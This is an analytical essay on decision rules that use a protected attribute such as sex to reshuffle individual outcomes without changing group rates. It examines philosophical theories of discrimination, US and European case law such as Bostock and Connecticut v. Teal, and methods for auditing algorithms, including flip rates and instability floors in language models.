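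But one can also compare individuals. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen as saying that people can rebut a charge of discrimination by showing that they would have treated anyone else at least as badly in the same situation. The lender can say this to a man or woman who loses a plain coin toss. Under the xor rule, whether the lender can say it to a woman who loses depends on what counts as her situation. If it includes the coin showing heads, the lender would have treated a man better. If it includes only her finances and a toss still to come, the lender would have given a man exactly the same chance. Applying this definition of discrimination therefore raises the same disagreement about chances and outcomes.

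Some legal scholars think that discrimination can be wrong even without a comparison to how others are treated. *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice* (Simons, 2016) rejects that position in a reply to the law professor Deborah Hellman, who had distinguished comparative from noncomparative conceptions of discrimination. A noncomparative conception seems more promising for someone who objects to the xor rule, since they wouldn't have to show that women do worse than men, but they would still have to explain what is bad about the treatment itself.

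One explanation is that some treatment demeans people. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were inherently unequal, and the encyclopedia reads this as partly about the badge of inferiority that segregation put on black children, apart from its effects on their education. Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that an act wrongfully discriminates when it expresses denigration and whoever acts has power over the person affected. The victim need not feel humiliated, so the account also covers people who defied segregation. A lender has power over applicants, but the rule "men win on heads, women win on tails" doesn't rank the sexes, just as assigning heads to one football team doesn't rank the teams. On Hellman's account, such a rule would be wrongful only if its setting made it demeaning, for example if a lender in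 a segregated town made black and white applicants toss their coins in separate rooms.

*Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman 2020) summarises three wrongs that Sophia Moreau identifies in her book *Faces of Inequality*: discrimination may unfairly subordinate people, infringe deliberative freedoms they are entitled to, or deny them access to basic goods. A deliberative freedom is roughly the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat one's sex or race as a drawback. None of the three wrongs clearly applies to the xor rule with a coin. Neither sex ends up below the other, no applicant has to behave differently because of the coin, and a plain coin toss would also leave the losers without a loan.

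### A fair coin that nobody sees in advance

Suppose the coin is fair and the lender decides who wins on heads before anyone sees how it lands. If equal chances are enough, the woman who loses has no more grounds for complaint than someone who loses an ordinary coin toss.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) turn Broome's theory into two conditions. People with stronger claims must have a greater chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. Both conditions depend only on people's chances, so the xor rule satisfies them whenever a plain coin flip does.

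Jain and colleagues argue that lotteries are often fairer than giving scarce goods to whoever gets the highest predicted score, partly because the predictions are so uncertain. In one census data set, 95% of people have a combination of recorded features that occurs among both high and low earners. They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment data, imagining a programme for people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year, with places for a quarter of the people in the data. Across the whole data set, 44% stayed out of work that long, compared with about 63% of those chosen when all the places went to the people with the highest predictions. Filling only half the places this way, and the rest by a lottery among people near the cut-off, lowered the 63% figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

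This argument supports tossing a coin for the middle band, where the lender can't tell who deserves the money more. It doesn't support using an applicant's sex to decide which side of the coin gets them the loan. The argument applies only to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because each defendant has a right to an accurate verdict, regardless of anyone else's claim. A court that decided verdicts by coin toss would wrong every defendant, whether it acquitted everyone on heads or acquitted men on heads and women on tails.

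When each applicant has a separate coin, sex also matters less than the formula suggests. Imagine that the lender paints "yes" on the heads side of men's coins and the tails side of women's coins, and "no" on the other sides. Everyone whose coin shows "yes" gets a loan. This is still the xor rule. But one could equally call the painted word the random term, R′:

R′ = P xor R
outcome = R′

Both sexes get a "yes" half the time. Sex always changes the outcome if we hold fixed which face of the coin lands up, but never if we hold fixed the word on that face. Applicants have no stake in which face lands up, so it is hard to see how painting the words on opposite faces for men and women could wrong any of them.

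People who hold the opposing view still have good reasons to ask the lender to stop using each applicant's sex to choose a coin, even if no particular refusal wronged anyone. The lender gains nothing from using sex, since a rule that ignores it would give everyone the same chance. Sorting people by sex or race may also send a message, and it creates an opportunity for abuse.

The paint argument fails if a single toss decides every application, as with the morning coin, so that one sex gets all the loans. If the lender does this only once, no later toss makes up for it. Each woman had a 50% chance, so this is equivalent to separate tosses under any theory based only on individual chances. But according to the encyclopedia, large disadvantages relative to fellow citizens, in goods such as education or status, can make people vulnerable to domination. A shared toss for something that important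 could put a whole group in that position, which is a reason to prefer separate tosses.

### A coin the lender has already seen

Now suppose the lender looks at the coin first and then decides whether heads means men or women. If there is one loan and one coin, the toss no longer affects who gets the loan, because the lender can choose either applicant and attribute the choice to chance.

This is wrong on both views. Spiekermann quotes Broome's remark that a person has a complaint if winning was "never on the cards", and it was never on the cards for anyone the lender didn't want to win. The real decision rule includes the lender's choice, even though it may look like a xor rule on paper. If the lender always chooses the meaning that favours men, men have a 100% chance and women have none, so sex has probabilistic influence. If the lender favours men six times out of ten, men have a 60% chance.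 Men and women have equal chances only if the lender happens to favour each equally often.

The lender has less control over the totals if each applicant has a separate coin. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the lender sees all 200 coins before deciding whether heads means approval for men and rejection for women, or the reverse. If the lender always picks the rule that is better for men, men get about 5.6 more approvals than women on average. But the lender can still guarantee a loan to any one person. If a male friend's coin lands on tails, the lender can announce that men win on tails.

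In that case the lender may be using sex only as a means of favouritism, and the people who lose can complain of that. If the lender meant to help men, the wrong is closer to ordinary discrimination. The encyclopedia describes how southern American states used literacy tests, which didn't mention race, to stop African Americans from voting. A lender who has already seen the result of a coin toss can use it to hide an aim in the same way.

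Lotteries are partly meant to keep such motives out. Stone calls this their "sanitizing" effect, and Spiekermann notes that even a biased coin has it if nobody knows which side the coin favours before assigning the faces and tossing it. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, uses a related argument to defend lotteries for school places, which caused a public outcry in Brighton and Hove, England. Saunders argues that when claims are equal, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. A lender who wants this benefit has to decide what heads means before the toss.

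Even that may not be enough if the lender can choose when to hold a lottery. In another of Spiekermann's cases, someone can either give a good to Y or toss a coin between Y and Z, but can't give it directly to Z. Someone who wants to help Z could choose the toss and still look impartial. Similarly, a lender could put a friend with a poor record into the middle band, where the friend would have a 50% chance.

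### When the coin is part of the person

The random term can also be a lasting trait, as it was for the loan officer on the telephone. Suppose half the men and half the women who apply for a job are assertive in interviews, and the employer hires the assertive men and the unassertive women. The employer hires half of each sex, but assertive women and unassertive men will be rejected every time they apply to an employer like this one.

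An assertive woman has a 50% chance from the perspective of someone who knows only her sex. Spiekermann would call this an epistemic probability, because it reflects what the observer doesn't know. An objective chance is based on the best evidence that is or could be available, and on that evidence she has no chance. An employer doesn't satisfy Broome's requirement merely by believing that they give people equal chances, so this employer is also at fault on the equal-chances view.

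One of Spiekermann's examples shows why an old source of randomness may not make a good lottery. Dutch universities used to assign some places by lot. In the example, someone uses the old lottery numbers 25 years later to decide between two people with equal claims to some other good. The numbers were random and nobody remembers them, but a person with one of the highest numbers in the country would have lost to almost anybody, and a lower number would have meant a different university, different friends and a different life. It is not very convincing to tell this person "you could easily have won". Spiekermann compares it to a Republican telling his former partner, a Democratic activist, that they would have been happy together without her politics. An employer who tells an assertive woman that she would have got the job if she had been quieter, or a man, shows a similar lack of respect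 for the person she is.

The loss is more serious when many decision-makers refuse the same person. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses. The table shows this rate for ten employers that each hire half of the applicants.

| How the ten employers decide | Ignoring sex | Using sex (xor) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coin tosses | 0.1% | 0.1% |
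| Assertiveness | 50%, all unassertive | 50%, assertive women and unassertive men |

If each decision is a separate coin flip, a person's chance of ten refusals is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Jain and colleagues worry that real employers may come to resemble the bottom row, since over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. In one of their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery cut the exclusion rate by more than 20% while lowering expected utility by 2%. They don't think inconsistent human judgment is an adequate substitute for a lottery, because social biases concentrate its bad outcomes on marginalised people.

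Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, treats repetition as part of discrimination. A single employer who rejects a qualified woman because of her sex may show disrespect, but Hinsch thinks she suffers the specific wrong of discrimination only if she meets the same obstacle at many employers or nearly everywhere. This seems too strict, since she already has reason to complain about the first employer. Hinsch's view does help explain why the case is so much worse when employers share a double standard.

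The exclusion rate is the same in both columns of the table, so it can't explain what is wrong with using sex. Hinsch's formal test of procedural fairness, which requires equal predictive values across groups, can't explain it either. If assertiveness has nothing to do with performance, the men and women who get jobs could perform equally well, and the employer would pass the test. Hinsch also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate, and permanent rejection for an irrelevant trait would presumably fail this requirement.

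Accounts of wrongful discrimination apply more readily here than they did to the coin. The employer's rule expresses a view about how women and men ought to behave and penalises those who don't comply, so Hellman could say that it denigrates them. Women also have to consider their sex when deciding how to speak, which is the kind of burden covered by Moreau's account of deliberative freedom. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, doubts that this account gives a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination. Even without that ground, the rule may contribute to subordination if it fills a company with men who take charge and women who defer to them.

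The employer could try the paint argument and say that everyone faces the same test, which is whether they behave as people expect of their sex. Formally, this works as well as it did for the coin. But the word on a coin places no burden on an applicant, whereas an assertive woman would have to change how she behaves to pass. The test also contains the double standard she objects to, since assertive women do worse than assertive men, and unassertive men do worse than unassertive women. The employer can't answer an assertive woman's complaint by pointing to the number of women it hired, because it hired none who behave as she does.

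## How does discrimination law treat a feature that leaves group rates unchanged?

In the United States, an employer who deliberately uses sex to decide whom to hire can break the law even if women and men are hired at the same rate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, a worker argues that the employer intentionally treated them worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In a disparate-impact claim, a worker argues that a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, excludes one group more than another and has too little to do with the job. Reshuffling changes individual outcomes but not group rates. Disparate treatment is therefore the more promising claim against reshuffling, because it depends on what happened to one person, while disparate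 impact starts from group rates.

### The but-for test

The main modern authority on individual outcomes is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which decided three cases. Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, lost his job after he joined a gay softball league. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, lost his job days after mentioning that he was gay. A funeral home dismissed Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. The Court held, by six votes to three, that firing people merely for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination.

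Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote for the majority, began with the statute's words "because of". In law, these words ordinarily require but-for causation, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without the cause. The test is to change "one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a crash happens because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, both mistakes are but-for causes. Likewise, an employer who fires women for supporting the Yankees, but would tolerate that in a man, fires them because of their sex, even though their support for the team is also a cause.

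For a worker with other features x′, sex p and draw r, sex is a but-for cause if

m(x′, p, r) ≠ m(x′, p′, r)

where p′ is the other sex. This is the formula for deterministic influence, but the worker has to show that it holds for their own features and their own draw. For deterministic influence, any values will do. If an employer used the lender's original thresholds, 0.6 for men and 0.5 for women, a woman who drew 0.55 would have lost the job because of her sex. A woman who drew 0.8 would have lost it as a man too.

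The second woman might still have a claim. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII so that a worker can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if it wasn't a but-for cause. But an employer who proves it would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages.

Besides causation, disparate treatment requires that the employer intentionally treated the worker worse than others in a similar situation.

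### Equal treatment of men and women as a defence

The employers in *Bostock* argued that they hadn't discriminated by sex because they were equally willing to fire gay men and lesbians. If equal shares of men and women are gay, an employer with this policy would fire men and women at the same rate.

Gorsuch replied that Title VII prohibits discrimination against "any individual", and that Congress used the word "individual" three times in the relevant provision. He imagined an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat the two sexes about equally as groups, but Gorsuch concluded that firing both people doubles its liability, because each has a claim. The employer in the last section's example, who hired assertive men and unassertive women, would be in the same position.

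The employers also disputed what should stay fixed in the comparison. They argued that imagining Bostock as a woman attracted to men changes his sexual orientation as well as his sex. They wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. The table shows both comparisons for the four kinds of employee that Justice Samuel Alito listed in his dissent.

| Employee | Actual result | Other sex, same attraction | Other sex, same orientation |
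|---|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | fired | kept | fired |
| Woman attracted to men | kept | fired | kept |
| Woman attracted to women | fired | kept | fired |
| Man attracted to women | kept | fired | kept |

If attraction to men or to women stays fixed, changing a person's sex always reverses the result. If orientation stays fixed, it never does.

Gorsuch thought the employers' comparison would excuse obvious discrimination. Suppose an employer hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. A woman who applies to be a mechanic would have got the job if she were a man. By the employers' reasoning, we should instead compare her with a man who applies to be a secretary, because he too fails to conform to 1950s gender roles. The employer would reject him as well, so rejecting her would not count as sex discrimination, a conclusion Gorsuch said nobody accepts.

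He also gave an everyday example that happens to be an xor rule. On a cool day, you open a window because the house is too warm. You would also have opened it if the house had been cold and the day warm. The window is open when exactly one of the two places is warm, yet the temperature outside is clearly one of the reasons it's open.

### How *Bostock* differs from the xor rule

The sex a person is attracted to is closely related to their own sex, unlike the result of a fair coin flip. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and four of each are attracted only to their own sex, while the rest are attracted only to the other. Dismissing all gay employees would remove 4% of the men and 4% of the women. But 4% of the men and 96% of the women are attracted to men.

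Because of this dependence, the observed probability of dismissal differs from the probability one would get by changing people's sex. Suppose the attractions of all 200 employees stayed the same. If they were all men, the policy would dismiss the 100 who are attracted to men, and if they were all women, it would dismiss the 100 who are attracted to women. The probability of dismissal would be 50% either way, as under the xor rule with a fair coin, although the firm actually dismisses 4% of each sex.

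An employer who knows whom people are attracted to isn't reshuffling in the strict sense either, because attraction is then one of the recorded features X′. Among employees attracted to men, a man has a 100% chance of dismissal and a woman has none, so sex has the strongest possible probabilistic influence. Only the overall dismissal rates are equal, so the policy is a case of parity with unequal treatment inside the cells.

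The employers' argument resembles the paint argument from the previous section, in which the lender described each coin by the word painted on it instead of by its face. "Attracted to men" corresponds to the face, and "gay" to the word. With a fair coin, both descriptions are independent of sex, so statistics give no reason to prefer either. In the firm of 200, orientation is independent of sex but attraction isn't. Tschantz's assumption that the random term is independent of the other inputs would therefore favour the employers' description, under which sex has no influence. The majority chose the description based on attraction because Title VII doesn't allow an employer to penalise a man for something it would accept in a woman.

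### The dissents

Alito, whose dissent Justice Clarence Thomas joined, accepted that Title VII protects individuals and that sex need not be the only cause, but he denied that sex was a cause at all. In his list of four employees, the two whom the employer fires share only an attraction to their own sex. They differ in sex and in whether they are attracted to men, so Alito inferred that attraction to one's own sex was the employer's real motive. He added that an employer may refuse to hire Scorpios, because Title VII prohibits discrimination only on the grounds it lists.

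Alito also pointed out that an employer could apply the policy without knowing anyone's sex, by rejecting every applicant who ticked a box to say that they were gay. At oral argument, a lawyer for the employees had conceded that this might not be sex discrimination. Gorsuch answered with the example of a form that has one box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic". An employer who rejects everyone who ticks it breaks the law without learning any applicant's race or religion. Alito replied that race and religion are both prohibited grounds, so a tick in that box always reveals one of them, but a tick in the box for gay applicants doesn't reveal the applicant's sex.

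Both judges had a point about the form. The employer's rule uses only the box, so sex has no influence on the decision when the answer in the box stays fixed. But sex helps determine that answer, so changing an applicant's sex while holding fixed which sex the applicant is attracted to changes both the answer and the decision. The majority's test can therefore detect effects that pass through another feature, which both of Tschantz's notions of influence miss.

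Several lower courts had held that firing someone for having a spouse of another race is race discrimination, even though the employer applies the same rule to everybody. These rulings posed a problem for Alito's argument. He agreed with the result, but on the ground that bans on interracial relationships had historically helped to keep black people in an inferior position. He saw no similar link between discrimination against gay people and the subjugation of either sex. His explanation depends on the standing of a whole group, while the majority asked only whether the employee would have kept the job if their sex had been different.

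In a separate dissent, Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued that courts should follow the ordinary meaning of a phrase instead of its literal meaning, and that in ordinary speech discrimination against gay people is different from discrimination against women or men. Gorsuch answered this kind of objection by saying that people in conversation name the most informative cause and leave out the others. If an employer rejected a woman for having small children, she would probably tell her friends it was because she was a mother, but her sex was still a but-for cause if the employer hired fathers.

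### Fairness to a class and fairness to its members

In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company refused to hire women with preschool children but hired men with children of the same age. The company lost even though women made up 75 to 80% of the people in the job, because among parents of preschool children, being a woman reduced an applicant's chance of being hired to zero.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer had a better argument about groups. The department required women to make larger pension contributions than men because women would live a few years longer on average and so cost more in pensions. Nobody disputed the statistics or accused the department of hostility to women. But an individual woman might pay more and die as early as a man. The Supreme Court held that the policy failed the "simple test" of whether the department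 would have treated an individual woman the same regardless of her sex.

In *Manhart*, every woman paid more than a man on the same salary. Sex therefore had both probabilistic and deterministic influence on contributions, so the case did not involve reshuffling. The department was trying to equalise the relation between what each sex paid in and what it could expect to get out, rather than the contributions themselves. The case shows that the Court will not accept equality between classes as an excuse for treating their members differently.

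In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to workers from majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Because she belonged to a majority group, the appeals court had required extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual". Under the xor rule, men lose when the coin lands on one side and women lose when it lands on the other. After *Ames*, men and women who sued over the rule would have to meet the same standard of proof.

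### Does a fair coin make a difference?

Suppose an employer uses the xor rule to choose between equally good applicants, so that men get a job on heads and women on tails. None of the cases so far involved a random draw, but Gorsuch's summary of the law, taken literally, covers this employer, because it relied on each applicant's sex and "changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice". A woman whose coin landed heads would have got the job if she had been a man. A man whose coin landed tails could make the same complaint. By the reasoning about Hannah and Bob, this second complaint doubles the employer's liability.

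An employer who wrote such a rule would probably lose. Its best defense would be that it treated nobody worse than a similarly situated person. Every applicant had a 50% chance, and the result of a coin flip is not part of anyone's situation in the way that being attracted to men is part of Bostock's. A judge might find this persuasive, but it requires judging the employer by chances instead of outcomes, and the but-for test is about what the employer would actually have done.

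In *Taxman v. Board of Education of the Township of Piscataway* (1996), an appeals court had to value a lost chance. In 1989, a New Jersey school board had to dismiss either Sharon Taxman, who is white, or Debra Williams, who is black. Both taught business and had started work on the same day nine years earlier, and the board considered them equally good. It had settled earlier ties by drawing lots, but none of those had involved teachers of different races. The board kept Williams because she was the only black teacher in the department. The court held that this violated Title VII.

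The board then argued that it should pay only part of Taxman's lost wages, because without the unlawful preference it would have drawn lots and she would have had at most a 50% chance of keeping her job. The court awarded her full back pay, which with benefits and interest came to $134,014.62, because this would put her in the same financial position as Williams, her equal before the layoff. The court therefore compensated her for losing the job, even though the employer had taken away only a chance of keeping it. If courts did the same for the xor rule, a woman who lost on heads could claim the job's full wages rather than half.

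### An unequal test with a favourable total

Disparate-impact claims are closer to the concerns of group fairness. The Supreme Court first allowed them in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). For most of its jobs, the company required a high school diploma or good scores on aptitude tests, which excluded far more black workers than white workers. No one proved that the company intended this, but it couldn't show that the requirements had anything to do with job performance.

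In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether an employer can defend a test with unequal pass rates by showing that the group that did worse on the test had equal or better results overall. A state agency required candidates for promotion to pass a written examination, then chose among those who passed. The table shows the results.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
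|---|---|---|
| Took the examination | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |

Black candidates passed at about two-thirds of the white rate. The agency then promoted so many of the black candidates who passed that black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. Four black employees who failed had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. They sued, and the agency pointed to the final promotion rates, an argument known as the bottom-line defence.

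The Court rejected the agency's defense by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII guarantees each worker the opportunity to compete on job-related criteria. An employer can't justify wrongly excluding some workers by pointing out that it promoted others of their race. The agency would have to show that the examination measured skills that supervisors need.

Justice Lewis Powell argued in his dissent that because the four employees had proved discrimination with group figures from one stage of the process, the agency should have been able to answer with group figures from the whole process. In his view, Title VII aims to protect individuals, but a disparate-impact claim can't exist unless a group does worse. He also predicted that employers who couldn't afford to validate their tests would turn to quotas.

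Brennan's argument in *Teal* rested on a different subsection of Title VII from the one in *Bostock*. He conceded in a footnote that the *Bostock* subsection, if it stood alone, might support the agency's focus on overall results. Thirty-eight years later, in *Bostock*, Gorsuch read that subsection as protecting individuals rather than groups.

*Teal* extends disparate impact to single stages of a process, but not to a feature that changes who passes without changing group pass rates. The four employees in *Teal* could show a gap of 25 percentage points at the examination, which later promotions only offset. If an employer tosses a separate coin for each applicant, the xor rule gives men and women the same pass rate at that stage, apart from luck. A disparate impact claim then has no group gap to start from, no matter how many individual results depended on sex.

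Federal agencies have been more willing than the Court to consider the overall results of a selection process. Under section 1607.4C of their guidelines on employee selection, they usually do not take action over one stage if the whole process has no adverse impact on any group. Brennan noted that the agencies described this as a choice about enforcement and "not a rule of law", and the four employees in *Teal* could sue despite it. Tschantz treats the policy as a definition of proxy discrimination with three conditions: the employer uses a feature, the feature is associated with a protected attribute, and the final decisions are also associated with that attribute. A feature that changes who is selected without changing group rates can meet the first two conditions, but it contributes nothing to the third.

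### Rules that break ties

The school board in *Taxman* used race only to break ties between equally qualified people, but this still changed their odds. Drawing lots would have given each teacher a 50% chance of keeping her job, while the board's policy gave Williams 100% and Taxman none. Race therefore had both probabilistic and deterministic influence, so the policy did more than reshuffle people who looked alike on every relevant feature. If ties were common, it would also have changed group rates, as the board intended.

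American courts have allowed some preferences of this kind. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a plan at Kaiser Aluminum that reserved half the places in a training programme for black workers, who made up about 39% of the local labour force but less than 2% of Kaiser's craft workers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Court let a California agency count sex as one factor when it promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson. No woman had held any of the 238 jobs in that category. The court in *Taxman* ruled the other way because black teachers were not underrepresented in the district, the policy had no end date, and Taxman lost her existing job rather than one opportunity among several.

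The European Court of Justice judged preferences for women by how automatic they were. In *Kalanke* (1995), it held that EU law did not allow a Bremen law to give women automatic priority over equally qualified men wherever women held less than half the posts. Under that law, a man had no chance against an equally qualified woman. In *Marschall* (1997), the court accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia that left such a man some chance, because it made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate justified choosing him.

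Section 159 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 works in a similar way. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group if that candidate is as qualified as the other. The preference must be a proportionate way of addressing the disadvantage or underrepresentation, and the employer may not have a general policy of favouring the group.

All these rules depart from equal chances in order to change a group's share of jobs, and courts accept them, if at all, because of that aim. The xor rule doesn't change any group's share, so an employer couldn't defend it as a remedy for underrepresentation. So a rule that uses sex but leaves each sex's share unchanged may be harder to justify in court than one that openly favours women.

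### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European law has a similar pair of claims. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment at work, direct discrimination concerns the treatment of individuals. It means treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another person, real or hypothetical, in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination compares the position of groups, and occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify the rule objectively.

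British courts have applied something close to the but-for test. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let everyone over pension age use a swimming pool for free. Women reached pension age earlier than men, at 60, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, because he would have got in free if he had been a woman.

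In a later English case, the Court of Appeal held that equal treatment of the two sexes as groups is not a defence. Al-Hijrah, a mixed school in Birmingham, separated boys from girls for all lessons and breaks from the age of nine. The High Court found no discrimination because the school gave both sexes the same quality of education. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2017. It reasoned that the school stopped each pupil from mixing with the opposite sex because of that pupil's own sex, and so treated each of them less favourably because of sex. The *Bostock* majority rejected the equal-treatment argument for the same reason three years later, under a different statute.

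Neither case involved chance, so the question about the coin remains open in Europe too. Under the Equality Act, the circumstances of the two people being compared must not differ materially, so the answer would again depend on whether the result of the coin flip counts as one of a person's circumstances.

### Weaker enforcement and what it means for algorithms

Disparate-impact claims in the United States have lost much of their federal support. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate-impact charges. But Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can therefore still bring these cases themselves, at their own expense and without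 the agency's investigators.

The order makes little difference for an algorithm that deliberately uses sex or race to reshuffle, because disparate-impact claims were never much use against such an algorithm and the order didn't restrict disparate-treatment claims. Proving intent is a harder problem for a worker. Suppose a hiring program, like the lender's, produces its random numbers by scrambling the whole application form. Sex would then often be a but-for cause of the decision, although nobody meant it to be. An employer that didn't know how its program drew random numbers could plausibly deny relying on sex intentionally.

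Disparate impact matters more when an algorithm uses a neutral feature to reshuffle who is selected and a single random draw applies to everyone. Suppose an employer uses the xor rule with postcode and tosses one coin for a whole hiring round. Each side of the river has 100 applicants, with 80 white and 20 black applicants in the north and 20 white and 80 black applicants in the south. On heads, the employer hires every northerner, and so hires 80% of the white applicants and 20% of the black ones. The black applicants' selection rate is then 25% of the white applicants' rate. Under the agencies' guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact.

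Postcode has no probabilistic influence here, just as the lender's morning coin had none. A black applicant could still use the actual hiring rates to begin a disparate-impact claim, and the employer would struggle to show that sorting people by postcode was related to the job. The applicant could not claim disparate treatment unless the employer had chosen postcode because of race, so the retreat from disparate impact makes this form of reshuffling harder to challenge.

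## Can either kind of influence be detected, and what have tests found?

Anyone who can submit enough applications to a decision system can detect probabilistic influence. Deterministic influence is harder to detect because the tester also has to repeat the random draw. Some computer programs allow this, although the result may depend on trivial details of the code. When the random term is a person's trait, nobody can observe what decision the same person would have received with a different postcode. In 2026, experiments on language models found that changing a name or a stated race often changes individual decisions while group averages stay about the same. Much of the change in individual decisions comes from the models' ordinary inconsistency, and none of the experiments isolates reshuffling by a protected attribute.

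### Pairs with a fresh draw

In a paired test, an auditor submits applications that differ only in P. Suppose the auditor invents an applicant with one missed payment and sends the form to the lender 1,000 times with a northern postcode and 1,000 times with a southern one. The two approval rates estimate the chances a and b in that cell. If the true chances are 60% and 50%, the estimated gap will usually be within about 4 points of the true gap of 10 points.

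The lender's computer makes a new draw for every form, so the test can't show how the two postcodes would have fared on the same draw. The xor rule and the rule "outcome = R" both approve half the forms from each side of the river, so their results will look alike however many forms the auditor sends. A paired test with fresh draws can therefore reveal deterministic influence only when there is also probabilistic influence.

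Measures based on a model's predicted probabilities have the same limitation. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak) scores each person by the largest change in predicted probability that altering the protected features can produce. In census data on income, predictions were less accurate for people with higher scores. If a lender used the xor rule to turn equal probabilities into decisions, everyone's score would be zero.

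### How often do identical applications disagree?

Many audits report a flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which changing P changed the decision. This number can suggest discrimination where there is none. If each of two runs has an independent 10% chance of approval, they disagree whenever exactly one succeeds:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

Sending the same form twice, with the same postcode, would produce just as many disagreements. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call this baseline the instability floor. For a yes-or-no decision with a chance p of approval, it is 2p(1 − p). They also show how it relates to the flip rate. If the two versions of a form have chances a and b, the expected flip rate is

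a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = ½[2a(1 − a) + 2b(1 − b)] + (a − b)²

The first term on the right is the average of the two floors, and the second is the square of the gap in the odds.

| Chance of approval, north / south | Flip rate | Average floor | Added by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 60% / 50% | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| 10% / 0% | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| 70% / 30% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

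Because the gap is squared, a flip rate is a poor way to find small differences. In the 60/50 cell, an auditor comparing approval rates would need about 400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the extra percentage point of flips with the same power would take about 20,000 pairs, even if the auditor already knew the exact floor.

In the 10/0 cell, southerners have no chance, yet the flip rate is only 10%. An auditor who measured the floor using only northern forms would get 18% and might conclude that postcode mattered less than luck. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate within the floor is not evidence of fairness.

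They recommend also looking at the direction of the flips. If postcode has no influence on the odds, a pair that disagrees is equally likely to favour either side. In the 60/50 cell, 30% of pairs favour the northerner and 20% the southerner, so comparing the two directions reveals the gap. But a test that adds up all the cells can miss effects that cancel out, such as when a lender favours northerners with clean records and southerners with missed payments. To find those, the auditor has to rerun the forms many times within each cell.

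Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the floor for language models making medical decisions about sixteen invented patients by running each case ten times unchanged. Their main model gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution about controlled substances, for which the researchers had given no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its floor.

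Part of this variation comes from "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing words. At temperature 0, three of four models on the researchers' own computer stopped giving different answers to the same input, and the fourth nearly stopped. A model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons, because small differences in how the service's hardware does the arithmetic can change the result.

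The floor also limits how much reshuffling is possible. If P doesn't change the odds in a cell, the share of decisions it can switch there is at most twice the probability of the rarer outcome, which is never more than twice the floor. With a floor of 8.7%, P can therefore switch at most about 17% of decisions. The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so nearly all of the possible switching is in the other 21.

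### Running a program again with the same seed

Most programs generate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An auditor with access to the lender's program can therefore test directly for deterministic influence by running it on a northern and a southern form with the same seed. The two results will always differ under the xor rule and never differ under "outcome = R".

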